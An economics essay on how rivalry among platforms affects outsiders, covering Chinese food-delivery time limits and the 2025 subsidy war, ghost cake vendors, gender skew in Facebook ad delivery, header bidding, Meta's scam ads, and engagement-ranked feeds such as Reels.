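Xiong Chongjun, a traffic officer in Shenzhen, blamed fierce competition between the platforms, which he said had become a contest over delivery times. There is some evidence that the platforms imitated each other. Meituan made riders stop at random moments and photograph themselves in uniform within five minutes, and fined those who didn't at least 300 yuan (about $40). Ele.me at first gave its riders 15 minutes for a similar check, with much smaller fines, but later cut the limit to five minutes. Restaurants also pushed for speed, and some switched to another delivery station if riders arrived too slowly.

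But both stations often belonged to Meituan, so some of this rivalry would have continued even if the two companies had merged. Meituan was also the larger company, with 64.6 percent of the market in the first half of 2019, and a rider in Zhengzhou who had worked for both companies found it more ruthless. If competition alone determined how hard a company pushed its riders, we might expect the smaller company to push harder, because it had more to fear.

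Cost savings could also explain the shorter time limits. In the third quarter of 2019, Meituan spent 0.12 yuan less on each order than a year earlier, and a company without rivals would also have wanted that saving. No study has isolated the effect of competition by comparing these limits with those in similar cities served by one company. The cost savings and the feedback from shortcuts would probably have shortened the limits even without competition. Competition may better explain why neither company relaxed the limits on its own.

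The investigation angered the public at both Meituan and Ele.me. The day after it appeared, Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility and longer time limits in bad weather. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, and critics complained that it made customers responsible for the problem.

### The subsidy war

JD.com began signing up restaurants in February 2025, and Alibaba launched a new delivery service, Taobao Flash, at the end of April. Meituan expected to spend an extra 15 to 20 billion yuan on subsidies that year but spent about 40 billion, according to *One Year Into the Food Delivery Price War in China* (Wang, 2026). Wang puts the three companies' total at 145 billion yuan (about $20 billion) in nine months, or more than 500 million yuan a day.

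| | Subsidies, April to December 2025 (billion yuan) | Daily meal orders, early 2026 (million) | Share of these orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | 40 | 65 | 52% |
| Alibaba | 70 | 50 | 40% |
| JD.com | 35 | 9 | 7% |

The order figures come from a source inside Meituan. JD.com's share is especially uncertain, since the research firm iResearch put it at 19 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

The industry delivered 80 to 90 million meals a day before the subsidy war and more than 200 million at its peak in the summer of 2025. Meituan was then losing about 2 yuan on each order, and its main competitors were losing about 6. All three companies' quarterly profits fell by more than half. Wang reports that an Alibaba executive told investors there would be no upper limit on subsidies, because competitors must not find out where Alibaba would stop.

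In the two-firm model, extra effort leaves market shares unchanged. During the subsidy war, however, Alibaba's share grew from about a quarter to nearly as much as Meituan's, so Alibaba's spending was not simply wasted. A single owner of all three services would have had no reason to pay for that shift, but it might have paid for some discounts to attract new orders. The industry still delivered about 124 million meals a day in early 2026, far more than before the war.

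The number of orders was also a poor measure of success, because it gave a one-yuan tea the same weight as a family dinner and was easiest to raise with cheap drinks. 每经网's *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期 美团三季报验证高质量修复成色* (2026), a Chinese business report favorable to Meituan, describes many of the orders Meituan's competitors gained as cheap drinks for customers who seldom came back. It puts the industry's total spending on the price war at more than 200 billion yuan.

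### What restaurants lost

Customers got more for their money, but restaurants paid for part of the discounts. Jin's *China's Food Delivery Subsidy War Erodes Merchants' Profits, Study Finds* describes a study by Fudan University economists, who used transaction data from more than 40,000 restaurants across China. They divided the subsidy war into a "heating-up period", from the launch of Taobao Flash to early July 2025, and an "escalation period" that began in July, when Alibaba announced 50 billion yuan in subsidies.

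Restaurants' average profits from takeout and dine-in orders fell by 1.7 percent in the first period and by 8.9 percent in the second. These estimates assume that restaurants kept the same profit margin on each order. If the discounts also reduced that margin, as seems likely, profits fell by more.

In July restaurants had 7 percent more orders a day than a year earlier but 4 percent less income, so the average order brought in about 10 percent less. Some customers who would have eaten at the restaurant ordered discounted delivery instead. Other changes over the year could also have affected these figures, but profits fell further as subsidies grew, which suggests that the subsidy war caused much of the decline.

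Restaurants that joined the discounts earned less on their orders, and those that stayed out lost customers to those that joined. Part of the restaurants' loss went to diners as cheaper food, so it was not a loss to society in the way that a pedestrian's injury is. But restaurants were still paying for a contest between platforms, even if they had refused to take part.

### What riders gained

JD.com needed riders as well as restaurants, and in February 2025 it promised to cover social insurance and housing fund contributions for its full-time riders. This was a large improvement on the arrangements Renwu had described, in which riders paid for their own accident insurance and often could not claim on it. One rider lost access to his policy when his account disappeared while he was in the hospital with a broken ankle.

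Daily orders more than doubled within months, which should also have raised pay per delivery. Zhang and Song, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, say riders were among those who benefited from the many subsidies and competing offers.

An earlier round of subsidies suggests that such gains may not last. In the platforms' early years, some riders earned more than 10,000 yuan a month. Sociologists in Wuhan found that such earnings became almost unattainable as subsidies ended and more people took up the work. One rider whom Renwu interviewed had made about 10,000 yuan a month before 2017, but made less than 7,000 in one of the months after the pandemic began. Like New York's drivers, riders can lose the benefit of higher pay when it attracts too many workers for the number of orders.

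There is less evidence about pay since the latest subsidies shrank. Meituan increased its bonuses for riders in the summer of 2026, according to 每经网, but summer is a busy season, and bonuses don't show whether basic pay per order rose or fell. Daily orders in early 2026 were well below their peak, so there was less work per rider unless many had left.

Insurance for riders has lasted better than the discounts. Injury coverage became nationwide in July 2026, and its cost contributed to a drop in Meituan's profit per order that quarter. Meituan also extended pension subsidies across the country (勃潺, 2026, *美团2026年Q3财报*). JD.com's offer may have started this expansion of benefits, but the government was also pressing for better protection. Riders' labor protections were a main focus of a national standard from December 2025, which the big platforms promised to follow voluntarily (Cheng, 2025,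 *New rules for food delivery sector*).

### Cakes from the lowest bidder

In July 2025 a customer in Beijing complained about fresh flowers stuck into a birthday cake. The shop's food licenses were forged, and it claimed to have 378 branches. According to Xinhua's *A Cake Order That Led to a Massive Fine* (2026), inspectors visited more than 20 of its Beijing addresses and found no shop at any of them.

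The shop was a "ghost" vendor, which had no kitchen and passed its orders to an app called Zhuandanbao, where bakers bid for the work and the lowest bidder won. Sixth Tone's *China Hits Top Platforms With Record Fine Over Fake Cake Orders* reports that the winning baker received about 20 percent of what the customer had paid. On a 200-yuan cake, that leaves about 40 yuan for ingredients, labor and delivery. The ghost vendor kept most of the rest, and the delivery platform took a commission.

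Investigators eventually found 67,604 such shops and 3.6 million cake orders. In April 2026 China's market regulator fined seven platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan (about $527 million) and fined their legal representatives and food safety directors a further 19.7 million. The platforms had failed to check licenses properly. They had also signed agreements with order-routing services despite knowing that these could harm customers, according to China Services Info's *Seven food platforms penalized 3.6b yuan*.

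Caixin's *Sweeping Probe Exposes China's 'Ghost Takeout' Scam* (2026) attributes the food safety risks partly to "cutthroat competition" among platforms. This is plausible, because a platform that checks every license loses shops and commissions to one that doesn't, much as a strict emissions-testing station loses drivers to a lenient one. But a platform with no competitors would also have earned a commission on every cake sold by a fake shop. The largest fine, 1.52 billion yuan, went to Pinduoduo, which had obstructed the investigation and was not one of the three companies fighting the subsidy war. The case does not show how many of the fake shops existed because of competition between platforms.

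The bidding among bakers did more direct harm. Customers could not see who was making their cake, so the auction rewarded only low prices. This hurt the people who ate the cakes, and probably also honest bakers, who had to pay for a shop and a license.

### New rules for the clock

Companies and officials have since changed some of the rules that made riders hurry. *Food delivery platforms to abolish late-delivery fines* (Wang, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Ele.me was testing a system that deducts points rather than money for late deliveries, and that Meituan, which had tried a similar change in more than 30 cities, promised to end late fines by the end of the year. Points are gentler than fines but can still affect income. In the system Renwu described, riders with more points earned larger bonuses.

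In August 2026 Meituan, Taobao Flash and JD.com announced that they would stop counting time spent at red lights toward delivery time limits. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) reports that Meituan's app combines live traffic-signal data with the rider's position and route, records each wait, and extends the order's limit by the same amount. Meituan had previously relied on rough predictions of these waits. Trials began in parts of Beijing and in several other cities, and Meituan expected to cover more than a million riders by the end of the year.

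The arrival time shown to customers will also assume an average speed of no more than 15 kilometers an hour, at which a three-kilometer trip takes 12 minutes. The same trip takes four and a half minutes at 40 kilometers an hour, the typical top speed of the scooters that Renwu's reporters saw. Under the new rule, trips by speeding riders can no longer lower the customer's estimate below 12 minutes.

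Running a red light therefore no longer helps a rider meet the limit. It still saves time for another order, so riders paid by the delivery have some reason to hurry. Announcing the change together probably made it easier for the companies, since one that slowed down alone would have risked losing impatient customers. Coordination may help companies give up a harmful form of competition here, although it helped the three German carmakers keep pollution controls weak.

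Cities had earlier tried to change riders' behavior by punishing them. Shanghai's Pudong district made riders wear electronic vests and deducted points for violations. Riders who lost 36 points could lose their registration or their job. On one avenue there, Renwu's reporters sometimes saw more than 70 percent of riders wearing the vest during the day, but far fewer wore it after the police went home, and even riders in vests kept breaking the law.

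*Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries* gives a theoretical reason why such punishments may fail. It models a government that sets penalties, a platform that sets the delivery fee and drivers' pay, and the drivers. If the government fines drivers, the platform may raise their pay to compensate, which gives them more reason to speed. If the government instead fines the platform for accidents, the platform stops promising unrealistic delivery times and drivers can slow down.

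Total surplus in the model is highest when only the platform pays the fine, as long as the fine is not so high that too few customers get service. The model has one profit-maximizing platform, so its argument for fining platforms does not depend on competition. The case may be stronger with several platforms, because a fine on all of them makes promising short delivery times more expensive for every platform at once.

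### Should the government stop a price war?

The regulator summoned the platforms in July 2025 and told them to compete more rationally. In June 2026 it published ten draft rules on subsidies. The rules would ban sales below cost, large and long-running subsidies that restrict competition, and forcing restaurants to join or pay for discounts (Xu, 2026, *China proposes ban on ‘irrational’ food-delivery subsidies to end price wars*). Platforms would also have to announce each subsidy campaign at least seven days ahead and disclose where the money comes from (Li, 2026, *China targets food-delivery subsidies with proposed disclosure rules*).

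The public comment period closed on July 17. The regulator said it would revise the draft and issue it quickly (戴, 2026, *我国将规范外卖平台补贴行为 征求意见稿出台*), but it is unclear whether a final version has followed. Subsidies had already been shrinking for months when the draft came out, and Meituan was making money on restaurant deliveries again by April.

The regulator argued that the platforms had used their capital to seize market share, and that the resulting competition hurt restaurants, riders and consumers. Zhang and Song argue instead that all three groups gained, and that JD.com's entry ended the dominance of the older platforms. They worry that the campaign against price wars will encourage collusion and protect the largest companies. They note that several industries have eagerly welcomed the campaign.

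The evidence supports each side on different points. Consumers clearly gained from low prices; City News Service's *Food-Delivery Price War That Served Up One-Yuan Coffee Faces New Curbs* describes lattes for one yuan. The Fudan study contradicts Zhang and Song's claim about restaurants, at least for the average restaurant in the summer of 2025. Riders gained insurance, and probably higher pay, while the companies were short of riders, which is hard to reconcile with the regulator's view that the war simply hurt them.

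The platforms have gained most clearly from the easing of the subsidy war. Meituan's core local business, which includes food delivery, made an operating profit of 5.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of 14.1 billion a year earlier, according to 第一财经's *美团：第三季度收入1156亿元，同比增长21.6%* (2026).

Higher profits per order also make each customer more valuable, while limits on discounts leave platforms with fewer ways to attract customers. Platforms may then compete on something more harmful than price, as New York's emissions-testing stations did. If they compete on delivery speed again, the new rules on red lights and assumed speeds will come under more pressure than they did in the summer of 2026.

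## Ad auctions: how bidders' rivalry affects people outside the auction

Advertisers compete to reach people who see only the winning ad, whereas delivery platforms compete for customers who can at least compare meal prices. Whenever someone scrolls to an ad space or opens a web page with one, software auctions off an *impression*, which is one showing of one ad to that person. The advertisers are the customers, and the person viewing the ad takes no part in the sale, so any harm to that person is harm to a third party.

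Advertisers bid against each other to show a person an ad, and would do so even if one company sold all the ad space. This rivalry affects who hears about a job. Exchanges and platforms also compete to sell the ad space, which affects how many companies receive data about the person.

### How the auction works

On Facebook, each advertiser describes the audience it wants, and every ad whose audience includes the person can enter the auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to rank the ads:

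total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person shown the ad will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a shoe shop bids $1 per click and has a predicted click rate of 2 percent, while a bank bids $2 and has a rate of 0.8 percent. If their quality scores are equal, the shop wins despite its lower bid, because its bid multiplied by its click rate is 2 cents per impression and the bank's is 1.6 cents. In a *second-price auction*, the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up, so the shop pays 80 cents for a click. Social feeds use similar predictions to rank unpaid posts.

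Advertisers usually leave the bid for each person to software. On Meta, they usually set a budget, and Meta's software bids for them without reporting the individual bids. Many ad systems also accept a target. If a shop will pay $20 per sale and a person has a 0.5 percent chance of buying, the software can bid up to 10 cents for the impression. A shop can instead set a target return, such as $4 of sales for every $1 of advertising, which also works out to $20 per sale if the average order is $80. The software lowers its bids if sales start to cost $24 each and raises them to win more auctions if sales cost $15.

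### A job ad that fewer women saw

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) studied an ad for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and math. A small careers website ran the same ad on Facebook in 191 countries, aimed at both men and women over 18. It bid at most 20 cents per click, but raised the limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 mostly wealthy countries where too few people had seen the ad after a week.

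The ad reached over 20 percent more men than women. The gap was wide among people in their prime working years, with about 663,000 impressions for men aged 25 to 34 and 496,000 for women of the same age.

Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, at a rate of 0.167 percent compared with 0.131 percent, so maximizing clicks does not explain why the software showed the ad to more men. Women also used Facebook at least as much as men did. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached did not clearly depend on women's education, employment or legal equality in each country, so the software had probably not just learned local prejudices.

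The remaining explanation was price. Facebook's suggested bids, which Lambrecht and Tucker collected separately, averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, or roughly 10 cents higher for women between 25 and 44. The difference may arise because women who click on ads are more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts, as data from an online retailer showed. Software bidding toward a target cost per sale would therefore offer more to reach women.

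Suppose the highest rival bid to show an ad is 40 cents for any man and 50 cents for any woman, and both groups are equally likely to click. An advertiser that bids 45 cents for everyone then reaches every man, at 40 cents each, and no women. The advertiser's report shows the low price but not that women cost more. If the shops bidding 50 cents for women left the auction and the other bids stayed at 40 cents, the same 45-cent bid would reach everyone.

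Real rival bids vary. If they are spread evenly from 30 to 50 cents for men and from 40 to 60 cents for women, the results are less extreme.

| Flat bid | Men won | Women won | Men's share of an evenly split audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cents | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 50 cents | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 55 cents | 100% | 75% | 57% |
| 60 cents | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With a bid of 45 cents, the advertiser pays an average of 37.5 cents to reach men and 42.5 cents to reach women. This gap is half the gap in rival bids, because the advertiser loses the auctions for the most expensive women. That may help explain why clicks from men and women cost almost exactly the same in the real campaign, about 12 cents each.

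Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on bidding suggestive rather than conclusive, because they could not see other advertisers' actual bids. Men also got more impressions of the ad on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter. The gap was largest on Instagram, but men clicked more often there, so predicted clicks may explain part of it. On Facebook, the harm looks smaller when measured by clicks than by impressions, because women clicked more often. The ad drew 3,507 clicks from women and 3,570 from men. Clicks were very uneven across age groups, which counts against the explanation that Facebook was evening out clicks on purpose.

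Economists have often expected competition to reduce discrimination. In Gary Becker's account, when some employers refuse to hire a group, their competitors can hire good workers from that group for less. In the ad auction, by contrast, the group that misses out, women, costs more to reach, so an advertiser who insists on reaching women and men equally has higher costs than one who doesn't.

Outbidding someone usually harms no one outside the auction, because the extra money that buyers pay goes to the seller. But in an ad auction, no bid includes what a woman would gain from hearing about a career. A retailer that expects to profit from selling her a coat rack can therefore win the chance to show her an ad, even when a job ad would do her more good.

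### Skew from the platform's own predictions

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation by running identical Facebook ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55 percent of the audience at very low budgets and under 45 percent at high ones. A larger budget lets the software bid higher, which corresponds to moving down the table. The table cannot explain why women outnumbered men at high budgets, but women's heavier use of Facebook might.

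The researchers then kept the budget and target audience the same and changed the ad. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75 percent men on average, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90 percent women. When they swapped the two ads' images after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

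In another test, they made images so transparent that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the ads with stereotypically male images to more men. This strongly suggests that software was classifying the images and predicting who would respond, rather than waiting for users to click.

The skew extended to job ads. Ads for lumber work reached audiences over 90 percent male and over 70 percent white, while ads for janitors reached audiences over 65 percent female and over 75 percent Black. The ads ran at the same time with the same budget and target audience, so they faced the same competing advertisers, and differences in competition cannot explain why the lumber ads went mostly to men and the janitor ads mostly to women. A platform without competitors would also want to predict clicks, because better predictions earn more from each impression.

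### What settlements and audits changed

In 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. This makes deliberate exclusion harder, but it also rules out the simple fix of running a separate campaign for each gender. Lambrecht and Tucker had already tried that, and Facebook had rejected the ads under its policy against discrimination.

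Meta's 2022 settlement with the US government covered how ads are delivered. According to the Justice Department, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty available under the Fair Housing Act. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see a housing ad with those who were eligible to see it. If men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's impressions but the ad's impressions split 40 to 60, the variance is 10 percent, because a tenth of the ad's impressions would have to shift from one gender to the other to match. Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta has to keep the gender variance below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of them and the race variance below 10 percent for 81 percent. The Justice Department said court oversight would run until June 27, 2026.

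The system changes bids. In the simple example, it might multiply the advertiser's 45-cent bid by 1.2 whenever the person is a woman, and the resulting 54-cent bid wins at a price of 50 cents. The advertiser then gets fewer clicks for the same money. A $400 budget buys 1,000 clicks from men at 40 cents each, or about 889 clicks split equally between men and women.

Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads with and without the system. It reduced variance, but reaching each person cost the advertiser more, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also found that Meta could comply with the settlement without reaching more women. Because the settlement counts impressions rather than people, Meta could show an ad to 250 women four times each instead of to 1,000 women once. This matters because the women who saw Lambrecht and Tucker's ad tended to see it more often than the men did.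 Meta could also comply by showing an ad to fewer men.

Some of the extra cost came from Meta's design. When Imana and colleagues split the budget between demographic groups instead, the ads reached more people in every group, at a lower cost than under Meta's system.

Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried a similar approach with a state agency whose Google Search ads offered help to small businesses. The ads had gone disproportionately to users whom Google labeled male. Google lets such an advertiser target men or women, but splitting the whole budget by gender would miss the many users who have no gender label. The researchers therefore included unlabeled users in the split, which reduced the skew while avoiding some of the cost of finer targeting.

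Meta has extended its system to job and credit ads, but *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) warns that ads for other opportunities may have the same problem. Corpus and Koenecke cite research finding that ads for predatory colleges went more often to Black users than to white users, so seeing an ad too often can also cause harm.

European regulators have objected to the predictions themselves. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook reinforced stereotypes by showing ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women, as Dotto reported for CNN. In October 2025 France's rights watchdog found indirect sex discrimination in Facebook's job ads, and Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

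### How exchanges came to compete

Facebook sells ad space on its own apps, but news sites and other publishers usually sell theirs through ad exchanges. Publishers used to offer each impression to one exchange at a time, in an order called a *waterfall*. If the top exchange met a minimum price of $3, the sale ended there, even if another exchange would have paid $6. *Header bidding* lets the publisher ask all the exchanges at once and take the highest offer. This competition clearly benefited publishers, who could now get the $6.

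It also put exchanges that ran second-price auctions at a disadvantage. In an example from *Optimization of a SSP's Header Bidding Strategy using Thompson Sampling* (2018), an advertiser bids $10 inside an exchange, the second-price auction closes at $8, and the exchange offers the publisher $6 after fees. If a competing exchange with a top bid of only $9 ran a *first-price auction*, in which the winner pays its full bid, and also kept $2, it would offer $7 and win. The first exchange would lose the sale because of its pricing rule, despite having the higher bid. If it had charged the full $10, it could have offered $8.

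*Why Do Competitive Markets Converge to First-Price Auctions?* (2020) generalizes the point. In its model, whenever some exchanges don't use first-price auctions, at least one of them can gain revenue by switching, so the market settles only when all have switched. Google's exchange switched in September 2019.

Advertisers then had a reason to bid less than an impression was worth to them, a practice known as bid shading. Suppose an impression is worth $10 to an advertiser and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $10. If the advertiser bids $10, it always wins but gains nothing. Its best bid is $5, which wins half the time and gains $5 with each win, or $2.50 on average. Bidding software therefore has to estimate the chance of winning at each price. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) devotes a chapter to bid shading.

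If bidders lower their bids, an exchange may gain nothing from a rule that charges winners more for the same bids. Some exchanges reported significant revenue losses after switching to such a rule, according to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023). Each exchange had a reason to switch, but switching did not necessarily increase exchanges' combined revenue.

Header bidding also did not end Google's dominance. *No More Chasing Waterfalls* (2019) reports that Google handled as much as 80 percent of header-bidding auctions, although publishers had adopted the method partly to reduce Google's control.

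### Personal data sent to losing bidders

Bidders need to know something about the person to judge an impression. All of them, including those that lose, receive a bid request that typically describes the page, the device and the rough location, and often carries an identifier that links the person to earlier browsing.

Suppose someone opens an article about bankruptcy, and the publisher sends an ad request to one exchange, which passes it on to 20 bidders. 21 companies then learn that someone is reading about bankruptcy. If the publisher sends the request to ten such exchanges at once, as many as 210 companies learn it, and only one of them shows an ad. The losing bidders pay nothing, and the reader has no practical way to find out what data they keep.

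An exchange with no competitors would also want many bidders, because more bidders raise the price, so much of this spread of data would exist without competition between exchanges. Header bidding adds to it by contacting exchanges that a waterfall would never have reached. How much it adds depends on how far down the waterfall publishers used to go and how many bidders the exchanges share.

### Scam ads and penalty bids

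In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10 percent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents that Horwitz (2025) described for Reuters. Meta also estimated that each day it showed users 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

According to the Gulf Times version of the report, Meta banned an advertiser only if Meta's software estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. Meta charged other suspected scammers higher rates. If 100 advertisers each have a 94 percent chance of being scammers, the 95 percent rule bans none of them, even though about 94 are scammers.

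Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* calls these charges "penalty bids", which make it more expensive for a suspected scammer to win an auction. Meta says they are meant to discourage scammers and that user reports fell in tests. It also told Reuters that the 10 percent estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads.

A penalty on scammers' bids could deter some scammers while making others more valuable to Meta. Suppose two honest advertisers bid 40 and 38 cents, and a scammer bids 90. Without a penalty, the scammer wins and pays 40 cents. If Meta bans the scammer, the top honest advertiser wins and pays 38, so the ban costs Meta only 2 cents. Now suppose Meta counts the scammer's bid at half its value. The scammer still wins, with 45 against 40, but has to pay 80 cents to match the honest bid of 40. A ban would now cost Meta 42 cents. A poorer scammer's bid of 70 cents would count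 as 35 and lose, as Meta intends.

The example also shows that Meta would lose less than $16 billion in revenue by banning these advertisers, because honest ones would buy much of the space. They would probably pay less for it, since scammers' bids push up everyone's prices. Scammers can afford to bid high because they don't have to make or ship anything, so their margin in the two-firm model is close to the whole price.

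Scam victims bear most of the harm, and predicting who will respond to an ad can make it worse. According to *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits*, Meta acknowledged in its documents that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. Even if nobody decides to target people who are easy to fool, a click raises the estimated action rate for similar ads, which then win more auctions for that person's attention.

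Market power explains Meta's tolerance of scams better than rivalry between platforms does. Users can't easily take their friends to another network, and honest shops have few other places to reach as many people. A platform with no rivals would have just as much reason to take scammers' money. Competition for users might even discourage scams, if people could tell which platform had fewer of them.

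Competition in AI may also have made Meta slower to act against scams. The same source says that Meta was reluctant to remove even some of the worst accounts abruptly, because lost revenue could leave less money for AI. Some "high value accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without being banned. If Meta needed the money to keep up with other AI companies, scam victims on Facebook were helping to fund its competition in a different market. But companies can always find a use for more revenue, so this stated worry does not prove that Meta would have acted faster without AI rivals.

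### When AI helps make the ad

Advertisers can now automate more than their bidding. Meta's Advantage+ tools use AI to do much of the work of adjusting an ad and finding an audience for it. Such tools help honest shops that cannot afford an agency. But software that adjusts ads to get more clicks or sales can also make fraudulent ads more effective.

Much of the recent evidence consists of allegations in lawsuits. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) describes a proposed class action in which three people from Florida, Georgia and Illinois accuse Meta of helping to create, place and target ads for fraudulent crypto projects. The plaintiffs blame Meta's AI as well as its ordinary ad tools, and no court had certified the class by early October, according to *Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026).

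Rhode Island sued Meta later that month, accusing it of profiting from scam ads and helping to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). It was the first state to sue Meta on these grounds, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads* (Washenko, 2026). Meta has asked a court to dismiss a suit over scam ads, arguing that its terms of service never promised to block all misleading content (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*).

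The claim that Meta helped create the ads matters because US law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. Ali and colleagues suggested in 2019 that Facebook might find it harder to present itself as a neutral publisher because it helps choose who sees an ad. That defense is harder still if its software also helped write the ad.

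## Engagement feeds: how social apps responded to rivals

Social apps make most of their money by auctioning ad space in their feeds, so they earn more when people scroll for longer. To keep people scrolling, they rank posts by *engagement*, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, comments, viewing time and return visits. Many people have several of these apps and can switch between them for free. When TikTok began taking up users' time, Instagram and YouTube copied its short videos and recommended more posts from strangers. Competition clearly caused part of this change. It is harder to tell whether the change left users worse off, and how much harm to people outside the apps would have occurred anyway.

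### Facebook's points

When someone opens Facebook, software collects the posts it could show and predicts how likely the person is to like, share or comment on each one. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (chance of a like × its weight) + (chance of a comment × its weight) + …

Posts with the highest scores go near the top. The predictions come from past behavior, but the company chooses the weights.

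In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favor "meaningful social interactions". In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported the new weights from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook also adjusted the points for how closely the two people interacting were connected. Without that adjustment, two invented posts might score as follows.

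| | Like (1 point) | Reaction (5) | Reshare (5) | Substantial comment (30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby photo | 20% | 4% | 0% | 1% | 0.70 |
| Angry post about an election | 5% | 6% | 3% | 4% | 1.70 |

If every action earned one point, the baby photo would score 0.25 and the election post 0.18. Under the 2018 weights, the election post scores more than twice as high as the photo, mostly because people argue in the comments.

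Facebook's public explanation was that talking with friends and family is better for people than passively watching videos. Hagey and Horwitz found a second reason in the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had already cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, so the company was not simply maximizing viewing time.

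Facebook's researchers later found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe also told the company that the new ranking had pushed them toward more negative messages. One Polish party's team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent. That estimate is self-reported, and parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own behavior.

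Facebook staff proposed removing the extra weight for posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company did so for political and health posts, but Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further if people would interact less as a result. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook also cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity didn't fall, so competition for users does little to justify having rewarded anger until then.

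TikTok cannot have prompted the 2018 weights, because it reached the United States only later that year. YouTube and Snapchat were already competing for people's time, but a company with no competitors would also worry about users losing interest. The documents Hagey and Horwitz described do not show how much of the fear was about other apps.

### Instagram and YouTube copy TikTok

Facebook's 2018 ranking still relied heavily on posts from people the user knew. TikTok's main feed, the For You page, predicts which video a person will want to watch next, whoever made it. Much of the public evidence on how Facebook and Instagram responded to TikTok comes from the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia in an antitrust case against Meta, which owns both.

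By 2021 Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing the time active users spent in the Facebook app by 4 to 7 percent, and by 17 to 26 percent among those who had already downloaded TikTok. Young adults had cut their time on Meta's apps by 11 percent in 18 months. Meta also expected to lose $3 billion in ad revenue because of TikTok's growth.

Meta added Reels, a feed of short recommended videos, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. YouTube responded with Shorts, which it first tested in India in September 2020, competing for the audience TikTok had lost when the Indian government banned it less than three months earlier. TikTok later told Australian regulators that videos on TikTok, Reels and Shorts were deliberately almost indistinguishable.

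Strangers' videos soon displaced friends' posts. By January 2025, content from friends accounted for only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram. Over the previous two years, Reels' share of that time had more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram. TikTok also became more like Meta's apps by encouraging people to import their contacts and message friends.

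Besides TikTok, the court listed five causes of the shift to strangers' videos: the spread of smartphones, faster and cheaper mobile data, better recommendation algorithms, outdated friend lists, and a growing reluctance to post in public. A company without competitors would have experienced all five, and it would probably have shown more recommended video too, since its users were posting less for their friends to see.

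Competition better explains the timing and the close resemblance to TikTok. It also explains why Meta accepted the shift to Reels even though both Meta and its rivals understood that it was costing Meta revenue in the short term. Meta showed fewer ads on Reels than elsewhere, and if it had not feared losing users to TikTok, it could have waited until Reels earned more.

Even without rivals, Meta would have wanted Reels eventually. It tested the feature by withholding it from a group of Instagram users. Those who had Reels spent 48 percent more time on Instagram, opened it over 10 percent more often, and were about 5 percent less likely to stop using it. With that much more use, Instagram would earn more in total unless its income per hour fell by about a third or more.

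### The ruling in FTC v. Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer regulator, sued Meta in 2020 for illegally maintaining a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC argued that a lack of competition had made Meta's apps worse, with more ads and fewer posts from friends. In November 2025 the court ruled for Meta. It found that TikTok and YouTube now compete with Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta has no monopoly in that larger market, whether or not it held a monopoly earlier.

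The US District Court for the District of Columbia relied partly on an experiment by the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people and paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. The paid group cut their use by about two-thirds. Apart from the phone's web browser, YouTube gained the most time from both apps. Whichever Meta app people weren't paid to use less came second, and TikTok came third. People evidently treat these apps as alternatives, which means *s* is high in the two-firm model.

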